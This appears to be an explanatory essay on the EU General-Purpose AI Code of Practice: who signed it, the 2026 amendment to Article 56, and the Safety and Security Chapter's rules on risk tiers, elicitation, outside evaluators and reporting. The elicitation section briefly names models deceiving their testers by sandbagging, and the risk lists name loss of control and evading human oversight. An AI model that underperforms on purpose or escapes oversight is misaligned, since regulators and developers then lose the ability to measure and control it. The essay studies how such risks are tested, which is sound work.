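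In 2025, while companies were lobbying for a two-year pause in enforcement, the Commission added an informal concession. Verfassungsblog (2025) described a one-year grace period in which the AI Office would not treat signatories as having broken their commitments if they hadn't yet implemented all of them. The concession gave up little, since the Commission couldn't fine model providers before August 2026 anyway.

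### Who signed and who refused

Kroet (2025) reported 26 signatories on 1 August 2025, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21:

- six large American companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM
- two prominent European developers: Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha
- thirteen others: Cohere, ServiceNow, Writer, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Pleias, Linagora, Domyn, Almawave, Fastweb, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta

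The number of signatories has fallen because more small organisations have left the list than joined it. All the large developers on the list in 2025 are still on it. There is no deadline for signing, so more organisations may join later.

The number of signatories is a poor guide to evaluation because most of them make smaller or specialised models. Under Article 56(7), a provider without a systemic-risk model may limit its adherence to the duties in Article 53. The Safety and Security Chapter probably matters in practice for about half a dozen signatories.

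Elon Musk's xAI is listed separately because it signed only the Safety and Security Chapter. In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Google and xAI sign EU AI Code of Practice* (2025), the company agreed that one part of the Code promotes AI safety but called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach". It has to show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties.

The Act doesn't clearly allow a provider to sign only some chapters of the Code. Article 56(7) lets the provider of an ordinary model leave out the rules on systemic risk. xAI did the opposite and signed only the chapter on systemic risk, and the Commission accepted this. The Commission treats all providers the same way, so a provider loses the benefit of the Code only for the chapters it leaves out. In effect, each of the three chapters works as a separate code. A leading developer could therefore sign the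 chapters on transparency and copyright but not the one on systemic risk, which covers evaluation. A court challenge seems unlikely, since the arrangement suits both the providers and the Commission.

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign any part of the Code. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI to sign EU's AI code of practice*, relaying a Reuters report, attributes the refusal to Meta's concerns about legal ambiguities and overly broad obligations for developers. Meta's refusal matters because at least one of its models, Llama 3.1 405B, is above the compute threshold. The leading Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are also not on the Commission's list of signatories. All four companies remain subject to Article 55 for any model with systemic risk that they place on the EU market.

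Google signed with reservations about copyright, trade secrets and delays to approvals. It may simply have judged that being outside would be worse.

### What the 2026 amendment changed

The European Union's amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, replaced Article 56(6) with effect from 27 July 2026 and left the rest of Article 56 alone.

| Matter | Before | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing whether a code covers Articles 53 and 55 | AI Office and AI Board together | Commission, "taking utmost account" of the Board's opinion |
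| Publishing the assessment | AI Office and AI Board | Commission |
| Monitoring whether codes achieve their aims | AI Office and AI Board | Commission and AI Board |
| Approval by implementing act, with general validity | Possible | Abolished |
| Common rules if a code fails, under Article 56(9) | Possible | Unchanged |

The amendment also settles the dispute over what "approved" means. Articles 53 and 55 still contain the word, but the amendment removed the procedure that used the verb "approve", so an adequacy assessment is the only form of approval left. Recital 41 of the amending law confirms that providers should be able to rely on codes "assessed as adequate". It cites Articles 53(4) and 54(2), but Article 54 is about the representatives that foreign providers appoint in the EU. The second reference is almost certainly a mistake for Article 55(2), which covers models with systemic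 risk.

The legislators abolished approval by implementing act, which would have given a code general validity, before anyone had used it. The Act never defined general validity, but on the most plausible reading, a generally valid code would have become the only way to demonstrate compliance, for signatories and non-signatories alike. Meta could then no longer have argued that its own evaluation methods were good enough. The legislators reasoned that an implementing act wasn't strictly necessary because codes have limited legal effect.

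The Commission therefore cannot make the existing Code compulsory, but it may still be able to replace a failed code with binding rules. Article 56(9) sets two alternative conditions for common rules. The first, that no code was ready by 2 August 2025, can no longer be met. The second, that the AI Office finds the code inadequate, seems to remain open, because under the new Article 56(6) the Commission regularly monitors codes and might withdraw its positive assessment after a review. A provider could argue, however, that the 2025 date limits both conditions. The parallel provision on codes for AI-generated content, which the same law rewrote, doesn't raise this question because it contains no date.

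Common rules would shift a lot of power to the Commission, which could write evaluation methods directly into binding law. The committee of Member States could block those methods, but the outside experts and the companies would have no formal say.

### Codes under data protection and platform law

The EU had used codes before, but it had not had outside experts write them in this way. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, associations that represent companies prepare codes of conduct, and a data protection authority approves them. The Commission can then give those codes general validity. Under the Digital Services Act, the law on online platforms, the platforms and other interested parties write the codes, and the Commission and a board of national regulators assess them.

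In both cases, the companies may hire consultants but control the text and are responsible for it. The legal effect is much the same as for the AI Code, since adherence helps a company show compliance but is not conclusive proof of it. The main difference is that AI developers have signed a code that others wrote.

The AI Office evidently thinks the method worked, because it used much the same process for a second code, on labelling AI-generated content. CADE Project's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* reports about 190 signatures by the end of July 2026. The first code has 21. Most of the difference is probably because the second code is open to companies that use AI systems as well as those that make them.

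### Who answers for the Code

Alexander Peukert, a law professor who co-chaired the work on copyright, has since published an analysis of the process. He finds the Code's legitimacy fairly solid, because the stakeholders, the experts, the Commission and the Member States all supported the outcome in some form. He is less satisfied with accountability. Nobody held a formal vote, and no single actor controlled the drafting, the signing and the approval. The experts could write the rules but not put them into effect, the companies could only accept or refuse the final text, and the Commission could approve a document it had not formally written.

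Peukert took part in the process he is assessing, and the confidentiality declaration limits what he can reveal about it. His favourable judgement of its legitimacy therefore deserves some caution. His criticism of its accountability is more persuasive, partly because it reflects on his own role.

In *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Andrews reported that others, on opposing sides, complained more sharply about the process. But Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, presented the Code as co-designed by the stakeholders.

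Campaign groups such as Corporate Europe Observatory complained that the providers' workshops gave big technology companies privileged access. The companies did have that access, but its effect on the text is harder to prove. The missing performance indicators and thinner rules on frameworks are consistent with industry influence, but the Code also kept external evaluation, which the industry's lobbyists had attacked. Leading members of the European Parliament, who were not allies of the industry on this law, called the final version "a compromise that retains core protections".

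Meta complained that the experts who drafted the Code went beyond the Act, and the American government accused the European Commission of forcing US companies to sign it (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). The Commission answers that the Code "does not impose obligations" and only helps providers meet those they already have.

Meta has a point about external testing, because the Code requires outside evaluators, with exceptions, and the Act alone does not. The Code doesn't make this a legal duty, since a company that objects can decline to sign and defend its own methods. Companies that don't sign still face considerable pressure, though well short of compulsion. They can expect more questions from the regulator, and they have to argue against a benchmark that the Commission has already declared adequate.

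Some legal scholars trace the problem to the statute itself. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) reviews work that questions how much political discretion the vague notion of systemic risk grants, and to whom. Palumbo, whom the paper cites, worries that these rules have less democratic support than comparable rules in finance, where regulators have more explicit mandates and indicators. The criticism also applies to the drafting of the Code, though it wasn't directed at it. When legislators leave "state of the art" undefined, whoever defines it makes choices about acceptable danger that voters never see.

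The 2026 amendment improves accountability in one respect. The Commission no longer shares with the Board the decision to declare the evaluation rules adequate, so Parliament can hold it alone responsible if they turn out to be too weak. The drafting process remains as opaque as before. Article 56 still mentions independent experts only as supporters of the process, and it contains no rules on how the AI Office should choose them or what they should disclose.

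## What the Code requires of an evaluation and what it leaves to the developer

The Code's 40-page Safety and Security Chapter sets out the steps of an evaluation, the quality the work must have and the report that follows. It leaves most of the rest to developers and does not name any benchmark or set a passing score.

In the invented example from the discussion of "state of the art", the developer's new model solved 22 of 100 hacking tasks in one-hour runs. That was below the developer's own threshold of 40 for extra safeguards, but a university study had shown that longer runs with better tools could double such scores.

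### The risks a developer has to test for

Under Measure 2.1, a signatory compiles a list of risks its model might pose and decides which of them are systemic. It starts from the types of harm in the Act's definition of systemic risk. Samwald and colleagues give examples ranging from major accidents to the concentration of power. The signatory must take into account any relevant information it receives from the AI Office or the Scientific Panel, but it makes the judgement itself.

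Four "specified" risks go on the list whatever the developer thinks of them:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes it much easier to develop or use such weapons, or makes an attack or accident much worse.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large and sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically.
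- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

This is more than many companies did voluntarily. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, cites a review in which fewer than half of the firms reported substantive testing for capabilities linked to large-scale dangers such as bioterrorism or cyberterrorism.

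### Scenarios and background research

For each risk, the signatory writes scenarios that describe how the harm could come about. Measure 2.2, a single sentence, requires only that the scenarios be "appropriate", including in their number and level of detail. This gives the signatory a lot of influence over the later steps, which build on the scenarios. For cyber offence, a scenario could involve a teenager who wants to deface a school's website or a well-funded gang that wants to shut down a hospital, and the gang would call for a much harder test.

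The signatory also gathers information that doesn't depend on the particular model, for example from literature reviews, incident databases, forecasts and expert interviews. Measure 3.2 requires it to use this information when designing its evaluations. In the invented case, an ordinary literature review should have found the university study.

### When to test lightly and when to test fully

Signatories test their models during development as well as before release. Measure 1.2 provides for "lighter-touch model evaluations" at trigger points, which the developer chooses and justifies in its risk framework. A trigger might be a date, a certain amount of training compute, wider access for users or a new tool. The invented developer could run 20 of its hacking tasks automatically each time the training compute doubles.

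These lighter tests don't have to meet the quality rules in Appendix 3. They serve as an early warning, and if the results are worrying, the developer has to investigate further or carry out a full assessment.

In a full assessment, the developer identifies the risks, analyses them using model evaluations, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts again. At a minimum, it has to complete this process before it places a model on the market.

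After release, the developer must reassess the model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for release no longer holds, though it may reuse any parts of the old assessment that are still sound. The Chapter's examples of such grounds include further training that changes the model's capabilities, a serious incident, and a material improvement in evaluation methods. If the university study had come out a month after the release, the developer would probably have had to test again. The developer must also update the assessment and report for its most capable models every six months, with exceptions such as when nothing about the model has changed or a more capable one is due within a month.

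### What makes an evaluation rigorous

Measure 3.2 requires "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations. Its examples include benchmarks, red-teaming and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a dangerous trait so they can study it. The developer may use these or other methods, but must include some open-ended testing, in which testers look for behaviour nobody has predicted.

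Appendix 3.1 then requires "high scientific and technical rigour", which the Chapter's glossary divides into three qualities:

- **Internal validity:** the results are as accurate as scientifically possible in the test setting. A developer might show this with large enough samples, by keeping test questions out of the training data, or by repeating the test under different conditions.
- **External validity:** the results are a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. The developer might document how the test environment differs from the real world.
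- **Reproducibility:** other people can get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions. The developer might have an independent party repeat the test, or give its code and data to the AI Office.

The glossary lists these techniques as examples, and the developer doesn't have to use any particular one. The glossary also doesn't specify how large a sample must be. For the invented model, 100 tasks seem to be enough. If they are a fair sample of such tasks, the standard 95% confidence interval for the model's true success rate is about 15% to 31%, which is entirely below the developer's line of 40%.

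However, the interval covers only sampling error. The test also assumes that an hour per task is realistic, but real attackers don't stop after an hour. Its internal validity is therefore reasonably good but its external validity is poor, and adding another 1,000 tasks wouldn't fix that.

### Elicitation and the imagined attacker

Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation. Their techniques must minimise the risk of underestimating the model's capabilities and the risk that the model deceives its testers, for example by "sandbagging", or deliberately doing badly. The appendix suggests fine-tuning the model and adjusting the computing time, tools, prompts and scaffolding (the software that lets a model work through a task in many steps).

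The Code also sets two minimum levels of effort. The developer must get at least as much out of the model as the misusers in its own scenarios could, and it must match the way people are likely to use the model. The second minimum limits the developer's freedom in choosing scenarios. If the developer plans to sell the model as part of a coding tool that runs overnight, a one-hour test is too short, even if the only attackers in its scenarios are casual and unskilled.

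The Chapter doesn't describe the misusers whom the developer has to match, such as a hacker, terrorist or propagandist who uses the model. It is much more specific about thieves who might steal the model. It defines outside attackers as roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months, up to a million euros and existing infrastructure for attacks.

A developer that chooses a weak attacker must still meet the general state-of-the-art requirement, so it can't simply use weak elicitation. But that requirement is vaguer, and the AI Office would find it easier to fault a developer for failing to match a specific attacker than for falling short of the forefront of research.

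The developer also has to test its safeguards. Under Appendix 3.3, this testing must include attempts to break the safeguards, and its depth depends on how much the developer relies on them when it judges the risk acceptable. The report to the AI Office compares the risk from the fully elicited model to the risk when the safeguards are in place.

### Testers, time and access

Appendix 3.4 requires evaluation teams to combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk being tested, such as virology for a biological test. The indications of expertise it lists are a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, having developed a well-regarded evaluation method, or three years of work in the field.

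The teams need adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Where appropriate, this includes access to technical details such as the model's internal activations and its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. They also need enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and engineers who can find software bugs or refusals that lower the scores. These engineers should catch problems like the one in the benchmark study by Hobbhahn and colleagues, where DeepSeek-R1 kept running out of tokens and scored poorly.

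The appendix gives at least 20 business days as an example of appropriate testing time for most risks and methods. This is the closest the rules on how to run a test come to a numerical requirement. A developer that allowed only five days would still have to explain what made its case unusual. Four weeks of testing is a substantial part of the schedule for a company that releases a new model every two or three months.

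### Outside evaluators and how to do without them

Appendix 3.5 requires qualified independent evaluators to test the model in addition to the developer's own teams. They must have expertise in the risk, adequate information security and, if they need confidential information, an agreement to protect it. The glossary defines independence as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. A fee for a single test probably doesn't make an evaluator dependent, but a small testing company that earned most of its income from one developer would be hard to call independent.

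The developer chooses the evaluator and must explain its choice to the AI Office. The appendix doesn't specify how many evaluators are needed or how much of the testing they should do. In *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation that took part in the drafting, welcomes the requirement but asks for more detailed guidance.

Outside evaluators have no veto either. If they found that the invented model could solve 44 tasks, the developer would have to report whether and how their input affected its decision, but it could still use its own figure of 22. In practice, it would then have to defend that choice to a regulator that had both results.

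A developer can do without outside evaluators if it fails to find any who are qualified. It must have searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified any evaluators it identified. It must also allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and justify the lack of outside evaluators in its report. A developer could abuse this exception by offering terms so unattractive that nobody qualified would accept them. The Chapter doesn't specify whether such a search would meet the requirement, although a signatory that acted this way would have trouble claiming good faith.

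The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Under Appendix 2, a model can serve as the reference if the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The reference model must also either have been on the market before the Chapter was published in July 2025 or have gone through a full assessment, with a report to the AI Office. The reference will usually be one of the developer's own earlier models.

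The new model then has to meet three conditions:

1. The developer doesn't foresee any materially different risk scenario.
2. On relevant lightweight benchmarks, the new model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error.
3. No known difference between the models could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk.

In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, Siméon Campos calls this a "pretty broad ranging clause" and one reason the Code concentrates on the frontier. The exception most obviously covers a small, cheap version of a flagship model. It also means the developer does not have to give outside researchers free access to the model after release, which Measure 3.5 otherwise requires.

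The exception is sensible, but it could let risk increase gradually from one version to the next. Appendix 2 allows a developer to disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk. Suppose a flagship model goes through the full process, including outside evaluation, and each of the next five versions solves two more hacking tasks than the one before. Each version completes its own internal assessment, so it can serve as the reference for the next. The fifth version then solves ten more tasks than the flagship, the last model that outsiders tested. No rule in the Chapter expressly prevents this, although at some point the developer would have reasonable grounds to think that the risk had grown.

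### When less than the state of the art is enough

Under the Chapter's first recital, appropriate measures "will often require" at least the state of the art, except where less advanced methods conclusively rule out systemic risk. This exception spares developers expensive tests that couldn't change the outcome.

Measure 3.2 and Appendix 3 do not contain this exception, so a developer that relies on it for its main evaluation takes a legal risk. But the recital discusses model evaluations immediately afterwards, which suggests that the drafters meant the exception to cover them.

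"Conclusively" is a demanding standard, especially when the evidence is a low score. A model may fail a simple quiz about computer networks because the testers wrote clumsy prompts. To rule out the risk, the developer would need reason to think that better elicitation couldn't help much, for instance that far stronger models had failed to carry out the same attack even with expert help. A developer at the frontier can rarely make that argument, because stronger models may not exist. The exception is more useful for older or weaker models that the Act covers only because they took more than 10^25 FLOP to train.

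Other parts of the Chapter require only "appropriate" measures, which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for their purpose, whether they reflect best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. So a developer may sometimes follow ordinary industry practice. The scenarios and risk tiers need only be "appropriate", while the evaluations and elicitation must be "at least state-of-the-art". The Chapter therefore sets a stricter standard for how developers measure a model than for what they compare the result with.

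### Risk tiers and the decision to release

Commitment 4 covers how signatories use test results to make decisions. For each of the four specified risks, a signatory must define systemic risk tiers, which are levels of risk at which certain safeguards are required. The tiers must be measurable and refer to the model's capabilities, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The signatory must describe the safeguards for each tier in its framework and justify how its use of the tiers keeps the risk acceptable. For other risks, it may use different criteria if tiers aren't suitable.

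The hypothetical developer's threshold of 40 hacking tasks meets the formal conditions for a tier, but so would a threshold of 80. The Chapter doesn't define an acceptable level of risk, so the choice between them depends on the developer's justification. The developer also has to estimate the probability and severity of the harm, but Measure 3.4 allows an estimate as simple as "moderate".

The developer must also leave a safety margin that accounts for, among other things, the possibility that its tests underestimated the model. The invented model is 18 tasks below the line. If longer runs could plausibly add 22 tasks, the margin is too small and the developer should treat the model as having reached the tier. The safety margin can therefore make up for a poor test only if the developer is honest about how far the test may have underestimated the model.

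Under Measure 4.2, signatories may proceed only if the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, the developer must take appropriate steps before continuing, such as adding safeguards, restricting who can use the model or not releasing it, and then assess the risk again. A signatory that released a model unchanged despite exceeding its own risk limits would be breaking its commitments.

CSET considers it critical that developers define the tiers in advance, because they then can't adjust their tolerance for risk just before a release. The Chapter doesn't fully prevent such adjustments. Under Measure 1.3, a signatory may update its framework "as appropriate", so it could raise the threshold from 40 to 60 when a new model got close. It would have to explain the change in a changelog and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it.

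Some frameworks also contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which typically let a developer consider how much danger its model adds beyond that posed by models already available. If a rival had released a model that solved 50 hacking tasks, the invented developer might argue that its own model, which solved 44, added little danger. Commitment 4 doesn't settle whether that argument is legitimate. According to the European Commission, the signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) records that the taskforce discussed these clauses on 17 July 2026.

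### The report to the AI Office

The developer must send the AI Office a Model Report setting out its results and reasoning by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer may send the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim version without delay.

In the report, the developer must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would change that. The report must also include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, and describe the tasks, how they were scored and how the model's capabilities were elicited. For each relevant evaluation, the developer must attach at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more samples.

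These details make it easier to spot a weak test. The invented developer would have to disclose its one-hour limit when it describes its elicitation. A sample might also show the model making steady progress when time ran out, which would suggest that a longer run could score higher.

The Chapter doesn't require the AI Office to approve the report before the release. The developer decides whether to release the model, and the AI Office can object afterwards under its enforcement powers. The public sees less than the AI Office does, because under Measure 10.2 signatories publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. CSET criticises this limit, saying it greatly reduces public scrutiny.

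### Who decides what in a test for cyber offence

The table follows the invented hacking test from the choice of risk to the decision on the result.

| Choice | Who decides | What the rules require | The invented developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | The Code | Every signatory must assess cyber offence | None |
| Scenario | The developer | The Code requires "appropriate" scenarios | A gang attacks a hospital's network |
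| Test | The developer | The statute requires standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and adversarial testing; the Code adds open-ended testing and scientific rigour | 100 hacking tasks |
| Elicitation effort | The Code sets a minimum, and the developer decides how to meet it | State-of-the-art techniques that at least match likely misusers and expected use | One hour per task, probably too little |
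| Pass mark | The developer | The Code requires a measurable tier, a justification and a safety margin | Extra safeguards at 40 tasks |
| Evaluator | The Code requires an outsider, and the developer chooses which | Independence, expertise and security, with two exceptions | A specialist testing company |
| Acceptance of the result | The developer, though the AI Office may disagree later | The Code forbids release if the developer finds the risk unacceptable | Release without extra safeguards |

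The statute alone doesn't fully settle any of the seven choices, and the AI Office doesn't make any of them in advance. A company that hasn't signed the Code wouldn't automatically have to assess cyber offence, and it wouldn't be expressly required to use an outside evaluator. It would still have to assess systemic risks under Article 55, and it could hardly leave out cyber offence if its model was good at hacking.

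### Should developers set their own pass marks?

The best argument for flexibility is that nobody knows the right thresholds yet. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) notes that thresholds play a key part in the Act and the Code, but that it remains unclear which are appropriate and how to set them. For example, no accepted method connects a pass mark of 40 hacking tasks with the probability that someone will use the model to shut down a hospital.

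A benchmark written into the Code in July 2025 might also be outdated by now. A fixed test could discourage better methods, which the Chapter's approach rewards. Its recitals recognise that a developer may achieve equal or better safety by more efficient means.

Henry Papadatos, who gave feedback on the Code's drafts, accepts part of this argument in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). He thinks regulators would struggle to set thresholds for every risk while AI risk management is so immature, but he wants future rules to move towards explicit limits, as in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration accepts less than one catastrophic accident per billion flight hours. Aviation regulators can check such a number against decades of flights and accidents, but no comparable record exists for cyberattacks that depend on a frontier model.

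The argument against the design is that the developer sets the pass mark and has an incentive to make it lenient, because a lenient mark lets it release its model sooner and with fewer safeguards. Two signatories with equally capable models could each follow their own framework correctly and reach opposite conclusions. The more cautious one would then face delays or extra safeguards that its rival avoids.

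The drafters relied on disclosure to limit this problem. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped the performance indicators and strengthened the reporting commitments instead. Good reports can show that a pass mark is lenient, but they don't make it stricter. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests frontier models, has published a template framework based mainly on the Chapter, with example wording and blanks to fill in. METR doesn't believe the template is state of the art or that it would reduce risks to acceptable levels. This suggests that a company could follow the Chapter's outline closely and still have a weak framework.

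On balance, the drafters were right to leave the choice of tests open, but they left the pass marks and the attackers that evaluations should assume more open than they had to. A common pass mark would probably have been premature, but they could have written a common description of the attacker, as they did for thieves who might steal the model. If the Code had a similar description for each specified risk that involves misuse, developers could still choose their own tests, and the AI Office could check whether each developer had tried as hard as the same attacker would.

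## What developers have done under the Code

The Code names no benchmark, so a developer that wants ready-made tests has to find them elsewhere. The well-known public benchmarks that companies already cite when they release a model are little help with most of the risks the Code covers.

### What the public benchmarks cover

The Safety and Security Chapter lists 13 capabilities and 9 tendencies that can lead to systemic risk, from hacking to colluding with other models. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) counted how many benchmark questions test for each. They reviewed public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google, chose five benchmarks that these companies report, and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam. The six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions.

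Experts labelled 597 of the questions by hand, and three language models then labelled the same questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the experts most closely, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies. It then labelled the whole collection.

| Capability or tendency | Questions | Average share of a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
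| Hallucination (stating false things as fact) | 104,640 | 61.6% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 17.2% |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 | 31.2% |
| Handling several types of input | 9,502 | 7.9% |
| Using capabilities in harmful ways | 1,857 | 12.4% |
| Manipulation, persuasion and deception | 642 | 0.9% |
| Offensive hacking | 31 | 0.02% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | 17 | 0.004% |
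| Autonomy | 5 | 0.002% |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0% |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 | 0% |
| Automated AI research | 0 | 0% |

Each benchmark counts equally in the shares, which add up to more than 100% because a question can have several labels. No question tested for collusion or conflict between models either. The remaining eight categories had between 11 and 1,353 questions each.

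The large totals mean less than they seem to. The study counted a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination, so most of the questions in the first row came from MMLU, a general exam in 57 subjects. MMLU's scored test has only about 14,000 questions. The study's count of 115,700 matches the full download, which includes nearly 100,000 practice questions borrowed from other datasets. Gemini also labelled 1,852 of the 2,500 academic questions in Humanity's Last Exam as testing a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, which is very likely a labelling error.

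The near-zero rows are more reliable. The hand-labelled sample probably contained no hacking questions, so it can't show how well Gemini recognised them. But even if Gemini missed nine out of ten, only about 300 of the 194,955 questions would concern hacking.

The study's choice of benchmarks is a bigger limitation. It analysed six benchmarks but left out SecureBio's biological tests, which its own survey lists among those that OpenAI and Anthropic use. It also doesn't cover the confidential work of outside testers. The study is now dated as well, because by mid-2026 developers were reporting scores on newer tests, such as Cybench and CyberGym, which test hacking, and a virology test that asks models to troubleshoot laboratory work.

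Prandi and colleagues conclude that public benchmarks can't show compliance on their own, and this is true of the benchmarks they studied. Developers have to build or commission most of the tests that matter under the Code, which gives influence to their own staff and to the few outside organisations that can write such tests.

### What developers disclose about their own tests

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, compared the Code's rules on elicitation with what eight developers had published. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic), GPT-5 (OpenAI), Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google), Llama 4 (Meta), Grok 4 (xAI), R1 (DeepSeek), GLM-4.6 (Z.ai) and Qwen3-Max (Alibaba). Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had described any elicitation methods. Google, for example, allowed 10 to 50 attempts in its hacking tests. OpenAI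 mentioned versions of GPT-5 without the usual refusals, but didn't say which tests used them.

According to a companion sheet from the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI named nine outside testers, including Microsoft, one of its largest shareholders. Anthropic named two, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. Google and xAI had used outside testers but didn't name them, and Z.ai had worked with a Chinese government academy on "general safety issues". The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of outside testing at Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

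Both sheets were evidence for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and contain no scores. The index's reviewers concluded that companies' practices fell below the Code's standard and that external reviewers were not truly independent.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) repeated the comparison with newer models and evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven academics and governance experts graded the companies, though not all of them graded every subject. Each reviewer weighed six indicators as they saw fit and gave one letter grade for risk assessment as a whole, so elicitation and outside testing have no separate grades. The index averages the reviewers' grades.

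| Company and model | Signed the Code? | Elicitation methods disclosed | Outside testers named | Grade for risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | Several | UK AI Security Institute | C+ |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Yes | Several | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, the UK institute and its US counterpart | C+ |
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | Several | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | C+ |
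| Meta, Muse Spark | No | Several | Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio and five others | D+ |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Safety and Security Chapter only | One | None | D- |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | Yes | None | None | F |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba | No | None | None | F |

On the panel's scale, a C means partial assessments with uneven elicitation and little external input. The Code requires state-of-the-art evaluations, but even the best companies scored only slightly above a C. The panel applied its own standards to public documents and to a survey that only five of the nine companies answered, so the grades aren't findings about legal compliance.

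Outsiders can learn little about a company's testing from whether it signed the Code. Mistral has signed the whole Code, but the index found no published tests of its model for weapons, hacking or loss of control. Perhaps the model isn't in the systemic-risk category, or Mistral has sent its results only to the AI Office. Meta refused to sign, yet it published a long safety report that names outside testers and covers a version of the model without refusals.

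According to the company survey, the longest continuous access any outside tester had before release was between two and three weeks at both OpenAI and Google, which is at most 15 working days. The Code's example is at least 20 working days. Google had given outside testers more time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, between three and five weeks. The companies' own teams may have had longer, so the outside testers' short access doesn't prove a breach. But it is an obvious point for the AI Office to raise, since its first requests for information covered external evaluations.

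### How OpenAI and Google tested for cyber offence

OpenAI and Google each define levels of hacking ability in their safety frameworks. The table compares their latest models in the 2026 index, which summarises system cards (the documents developers publish with a new model).

| Step | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | "High", then "Critical" | An alert threshold, then "Cyber Uplift Level 1" |
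| Result | High, but not Critical | Above the alert threshold, but below Level 1 |
| Reason given | The model couldn't build complete, working attacks on well-defended real targets by itself | The model was better than Gemini 3 Pro, but not by enough |
| Main tests | Hacking puzzles, 34 tasks on software flaws, 15 simulated networks, and an open-ended search for flaws in widely used software | 50 challenges in four skills, and a newer set that simulates whole attacks |
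| Elicitation | Ready-installed hacking tools and up to 16 runs | Command line, web search and a planning aid, with and without the "Deep Think" reasoning mode |
| Outside testers | Irregular and the UK and US government institutes | Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, which between them covered four types of risk |
| Who decided | OpenAI, whose leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group | Google; the index found it unclear who could stop a release against the executives' wishes |

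GPT-5.5 has reached OpenAI's High level for hacking ability, while Gemini 3.1 Pro hasn't reached Google's Level 1. The companies used different tests and set different thresholds, so these results don't show which model is better at hacking. To compare the models, someone would have to run both on the same tasks with the same effort, and the Code doesn't require this.

GPT-5.5 did so well on the hacking puzzles that they no longer reveal much. OpenAI's case that the model is below Critical therefore depends heavily on its open-ended search for flaws in real software. That test is more realistic than the puzzles but harder for others to repeat, and a failure to find an attack may only mean that the testers stopped too early.

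In Google's tests, Gemini did much worse at hacking in Deep Think mode, even though that mode gives it more computing time. Testing only that mode would have underestimated the model. Google tested Gemini with and without Deep Think, which is what the Code's rules on elicitation are meant to encourage. It modified the model after the final round of tests but described the changes.

The panel recommends that OpenAI and Google make their thresholds measurable. The Code requires measurable tiers, so if the panel is right, at least the public versions of the companies' frameworks don't meet that requirement. METR's template framework has a measurable tier for models that succeed half the time at hacking tasks that would take a typical human expert eight hours. An outsider with suitable tasks could check whether a model meets it.

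Anthropic made no decision on hacking for Claude Opus 4.7 under its own framework, even though the Code requires signatories to define risk tiers for cyber offence. The company may define those tiers in a document it gives the AI Office. In Anthropic's tests, the model solved 96% of a set of Cybench puzzles at the first attempt, and the UK AI Security Institute tested it in a simulated attack on a company network. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic ran its own hacking tests at default effort with extended reasoning switched off, although the model had a separate tool for thinking between steps. The published summary doesn't show whether stronger settings would have raised the scores.

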